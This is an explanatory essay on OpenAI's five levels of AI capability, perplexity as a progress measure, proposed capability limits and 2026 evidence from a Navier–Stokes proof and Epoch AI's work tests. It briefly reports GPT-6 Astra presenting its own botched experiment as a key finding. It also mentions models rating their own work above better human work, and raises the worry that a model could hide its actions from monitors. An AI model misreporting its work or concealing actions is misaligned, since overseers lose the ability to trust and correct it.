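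Spending on agents grew even faster. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Part of this growth may come from researchers switching to more expensive models. Asked hypothetically in a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents.

These measures are much more specific than the five levels, but they cover only research at OpenAI. A success rate on OpenAI's internal code wouldn't show whether the same agent could run a customer's marketing campaign for a week.

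### Progress as a single number

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. He argued that techniques for building AI systems mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a long time.

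To calculate perplexity, a developer gives the model text it hasn't seen in training and records the probability it assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the log-perplexity is −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*, and the perplexity is *e* raised to that power. If a model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

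OpenAI tests its models on its own internal source code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the log-perplexities that Pachocki disclosed. The right-hand column converts them on the assumption that he used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
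| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

These small differences add up over a long text. A drop of 0.08 per token, as between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, makes a typical 100-token passage *e*⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable.

Perplexity is more precise than the five levels, but it misses some of what they were meant to capture. According to OpenAI, letting a model reason step by step doesn't lower its perplexity. Altman thought that kind of reasoning had taken OpenAI to Level 2 in 2024, so perplexity alone wouldn't reflect that advance.

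If developers capped perplexity to limit AI progress, models could still keep improving. Ivanov estimated how fast in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using reasoning models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 52% as fast as the best scores among such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a cap pushed developers to put all their effort into other kinds of improvement.

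Others were fairly positive about the proposal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes Tenobrus, of the AI evaluation group METR, who doubted that it was exactly the right measure for pacing AI development but preferred it to measuring computing power alone. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, and perplexity reflects some of those gains.

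### Limits instead of levels

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman call for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. They back perplexity as the shared measure and call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Their two principles, as Constantin (2026) describes them in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, are that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

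Altman's statement that OpenAI had reached Level 2 triggered no action. The new proposal also uses a scale with steps, but reaching a threshold would mean stopping until the safeguards were good enough.

Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, but they don't say where it should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that didn't. A perplexity score alone can't show whether people can monitor a model, because two models could predict text equally well while one was much better at hiding its actions. Companies would need a separate test of monitoring to decide which perplexity score to set as the limit.

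## How did outsiders receive the scale, and has it held up?

Early commentary on the five levels was mostly skeptical. Reporters found the scale vague, noticed that it left out AGI, and suspected that it served OpenAI's interests. Some of these complaints are now easier to judge, because AI systems have since solved a famous problem in mathematics but still fall short at ordinary office work.

### What critics said in 2024

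Goldman noticed that AGI was missing from the levels and asked where artificial superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than all humans combined, would go. She also suspected that the vagueness was useful to OpenAI, because being close to Level 2 made the company look neither behind its rivals nor alarmingly far ahead, and it could still jump a level or two and announce AGI.

Her main complaint has held up well. When Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, his reported remarks didn't mention a level, and nobody could use the scale to check his claim. Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI in education, read the remark in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* as a claim about history rather than a test result. Bauschard called GPT-6 Astra "proto-AGI" without using the five levels. In Bauschard's view, it was a big advance in agency and computer use, but the public evidence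 didn't show open-ended invention or superiority at most economically valuable work.

Ars Technica saw the scale as a communications tool for investors and warned that a linear scale could feed unrealistic expectations. The first point is hard to deny, since OpenAI planned from the start to show investors the levels, but a scale made for investors can still be accurate. The warning about expectations is more serious. Numbered levels suggest that anything at Level 4 can also do everything at Level 3, so someone who hears that AI has started inventing things may assume that it can also be trusted with routine work such as handling invoices.

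Axios was kinder to the scale. It thought it was good that a company spending billions to reach AGI was taking care to define it, but worried that AI companies were only moving their "hand-waving from one set of words to another".

"Human-level" may also not be the right name for what the scale measures. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that a system could greatly outperform people by thinking much faster, by combining many minds, or by thinking better. A Level 2 system that solves doctorate-level problems in seconds might already qualify on speed, at least for those problems, and a Level 5 system sounds like many minds combined.

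But a system doesn't have to be superhuman to reach the higher levels, since people already invent things and run organizations. On a literal reading, an AI that could do all the work of a two-person bakery would reach Level 5 without outperforming the bakers. The objection is stronger against a system that does the work of a large company in an afternoon, but OpenAI's descriptions don't distinguish between the two systems.

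### The case for the scale

The levels have the advantage of being easy to remember. Few people could recite the white paper's four components of agenticness, but most can see roughly how an agent differs from a chatbot.

The levels also led OpenAI to make public claims that people could later check. In July 2024 the company said it was close to Level 2, and two months later it released o1. Axios reported at the time that skeptics expected language models to become unaffordable before they reached human-level reasoning. Altman then predicted that Level 3 would follow relatively quickly, and OpenAI released agents for coding and research in 2025. Its big mathematical result came in 2026. In 2024, the scale was a fairly good guide to what OpenAI would do next.

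This record is less impressive as a forecast than it looks, because OpenAI announced what it planned to build and then built it. The vague wording also made the levels easier to reach.

### Google DeepMind's alternative

Eight months before Bloomberg's story, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a different scheme in *Levels of AGI* (2023). It grades a system's performance separately from its generality, the range of tasks it can do. The performance levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, a competent general system must match the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an expert system the 90th and a virtuoso system the 99th, while a superhuman system must outperform everyone.

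"Levels of AGI" rates performance and generality separately, which makes it easier to describe systems that are much stronger in some areas than others. It rates AlphaGo, which has no good place on OpenAI's scale, as a "virtuoso" at one narrow task, while the general-purpose systems of around 2024 were only "emerging".

Axios pointed out that neither OpenAI's nor DeepMind's five levels mention AI becoming autonomous, in the sense of acting on its own initiative. That is true of DeepMind's performance levels, but its paper grades autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Presgraves notes that this scale describes how people choose to deploy a system, not how far the system can direct itself. The scale therefore avoids some of the confusion between ability and permission found in the white paper's "independent execution".

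The objection applies more directly to OpenAI. Its Level 3 agents can work for days, but on a job a user gave them. Presgraves argues that even a Level 5 system could be a tool with no lasting identity. This doesn't matter if you only want to know how much work AI can do, but it is a problem if you're worried about AI pursuing projects nobody asked for, because a system could start doing so at any level or never.

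DeepMind's scheme has gaps too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, finds that the scheme doesn't fully specify how percentiles translate into levels and has no set procedure for revising them. To see whether a model is "competent", someone would have to choose the tasks, recruit skilled adults and give them and the model the same test. Google DeepMind returned to the subject in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which calls the levels a first step and says existing tests still lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes instead measuring a range of mental abilities, of which Presgraves counts ten, including perception, memory and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking).

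### Each step changes several things at once

Neither OpenAI nor Shavit and colleagues have matched the five levels to the components of agenticness. Going by Bloomberg's descriptions, a rough match might look like this:

| Step | Goal complexity | Environmental complexity | Adaptability | Independent execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots to reasoners | Harder problems | Little change | Can handle less familiar problems | Works through more steps before answering |
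| Reasoners to agents | Longer jobs, though not always harder ones | Much greater: tools, other people, several days | Must recover when something breaks | Much greater |
| Agents to innovators | Much harder: the answer may not exist yet | May not change | Must get past dead ends nobody has mapped | May not change |
| Innovators to organizations | Many goals, some of which conflict | Customers, suppliers and regulators, over years | Must cope with changes in the market or the law | Greater, if few people stay involved |

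Each step changes more than one component, and the biggest changes are in different columns. Going from reasoners to agents mostly changes the environment and independence, whereas going from agents to innovators mostly changes the difficulty of the goal. These could improve in either order. A system that gets much better at hard problems but only slightly better at handling messy surroundings might do some Level 4 work while remaining a mediocre Level 3 agent.

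### Did invention arrive before dependable agency?

Something close to that happened in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether they can "blow up", producing infinite speeds. OpenAI's proof shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026). Formal verification, in which a computer checks every step, took another 17 hours, according to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026).

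This is new mathematics, so it easily satisfies "AI that can aid in invention". Whether it satisfies the stronger reading, in which the AI supplies the idea, depends partly on a dispute over credit. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, and that OpenAI has denied all allegations about the proof's origins. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI, but the article's summary credits "mathematicians at OpenAI".

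Other complaints matter less for Level 4. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the $1 million prize only through a controversial loophole, but a theorem can be new without winning a prize. Landymore (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...* that mathematicians found the proof nearly incomprehensible, though the computer check shows that it is correct. Still, Altman once compared innovators to a scientist who figures out a poorly understood phenomenon, and a proof that people can't follow does less to help them understand fluids.

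Results are very different for everyday work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on jobs its own staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee.

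Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the models completed 65% of the tasks. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, though a careful junior researcher would probably have wondered why so many answers were blank.

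Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met its employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, which isn't what you'd hope for from a Level 4 system.

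The score of zero slightly understates what the models can do. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will always make the models look bad. The result also depends on the standard used, since two Claude models matched the level of a contractor, but not an employee, at analyzing a data center.

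Epoch is also only one employer, but a test of freelance work gives a similar result. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's work on real paid projects, from architecture to video editing, is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Both fell short on most projects, but progress has been fast, since the best agent at the benchmark's release managed 2.5%. These models are also older than the ones in Epoch's tests.

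AI can solve a Millennium Prize problem and still struggle with a graphic, probably in part because a computer can check a proof. Suppose 10,000 agents each try a problem independently, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. About 10 should succeed, and a proof checker can pick those out from the failures. OpenAI's agents may well have shared their work instead of trying separately, but reliable checking would help then too.

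Nobody has a program that checks whether a chart is clear or a research plan is worth the money. Without one, the ten good attempts are hard to find, and AI models aren't yet dependable judges of this kind of work. In Epoch's November test, they rated their own output above better work by humans. An employer usually wants the first attempt to be good enough, and a success rate of 1 in 1,000 is too low for that.

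AI could invent things, at least in mathematics, before it could act as a dependable everyday agent. This doesn't quite mean that it skipped Level 3, because the Navier–Stokes agents worked for more than three and a half days, which fits Bloomberg's "several days" if you ignore how narrow the job was. OpenAI's order holds if one impressive case is enough to reach a level, but not if Level 3 requires agents to reliably finish most ordinary jobs.

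### Do 10,000 agents make an organization?

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to match that, although an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or less than an hour of a person's. The run was therefore the size of a large organization and far faster than humans, which gives some support to the objection that the upper levels are about superintelligence.

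But having many agents, even well-coordinated ones, isn't enough for Level 5, which requires AI to do the work of an organization. The agents had one goal, and everyone could agree on what would count as reaching it. An organization also has to decide which goals are worth pursuing, split a limited budget between them and deal with outsiders who want something else.

Epoch's test is closer to what Level 5 requires, since its tasks come from the work of a real, fairly small organization. Passing all 11 tasks still wouldn't be enough, because running an organization also involves choosing the next project and noticing when two teams are doing the same thing. On current results, the models can't yet do the individual tasks to Epoch's standard.

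### Why the levels couldn't serve as a standard

OpenAI's levels and SAE's driving levels both rank automation by number, but DeepMind's scheme is closer to SAE's. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Morris and colleagues modeled DeepMind's scheme on the SAE levels so that each level could have its own metrics, risks and ways for people to work with the system. As far as the public knows, OpenAI's levels have none of these.

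SAE doesn't need a performance test because engineers can tell from a car's design who is supposed to drive. OpenAI's levels describe ability, so someone has to test the system and decide how often it must succeed. OpenAI's agents have an estimated 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, so they would pass a Level 3 test for such tasks if the pass mark were 40% and fail if it were 90%.

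*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) shows that levels can have numeric pass marks. A system at its first agentic level must use at least three tools and succeed at least 60% of the time when conditions change slightly. At the next level, the system must keep improving in at least one field for at least seven days in a row. Two people applying such a rule to the same test results should get the same answer, though it's reasonable to ask why the mark is 60% and not 80%.

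A standard would also have to state the operating conditions. An SAE Level 4 car drives itself only within a stated area. An AI system's level could similarly depend on the field, the tools, the computing budget and the amount of human help. "Level 4 in mathematics, with 10,000 agents and a proof checker" is a fairly clear claim, but "Level 4" alone might lead a drug company to expect the same performance from one agent in a laboratory, where experiments take weeks and no program can confirm the result.

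Someone other than the developer should apply the standard, or at least be able to repeat the rating. OpenAI drew up its levels and announced its own results. DeepMind's published scheme is easier to inspect, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that certification, future revision and the choice of benchmarks remain tied to DeepMind. Epoch shows that outsiders can do this kind of testing, though grading real work takes more effort than running a standard benchmark.

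Whoever took on the job would have to keep replacing the tests. Hong and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's finding that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A fixed set of problems for reasoners might be out of date within months, whereas a carmaker can keep the same definition of Level 3 for years because a better car doesn't change what it means for a person to take over.
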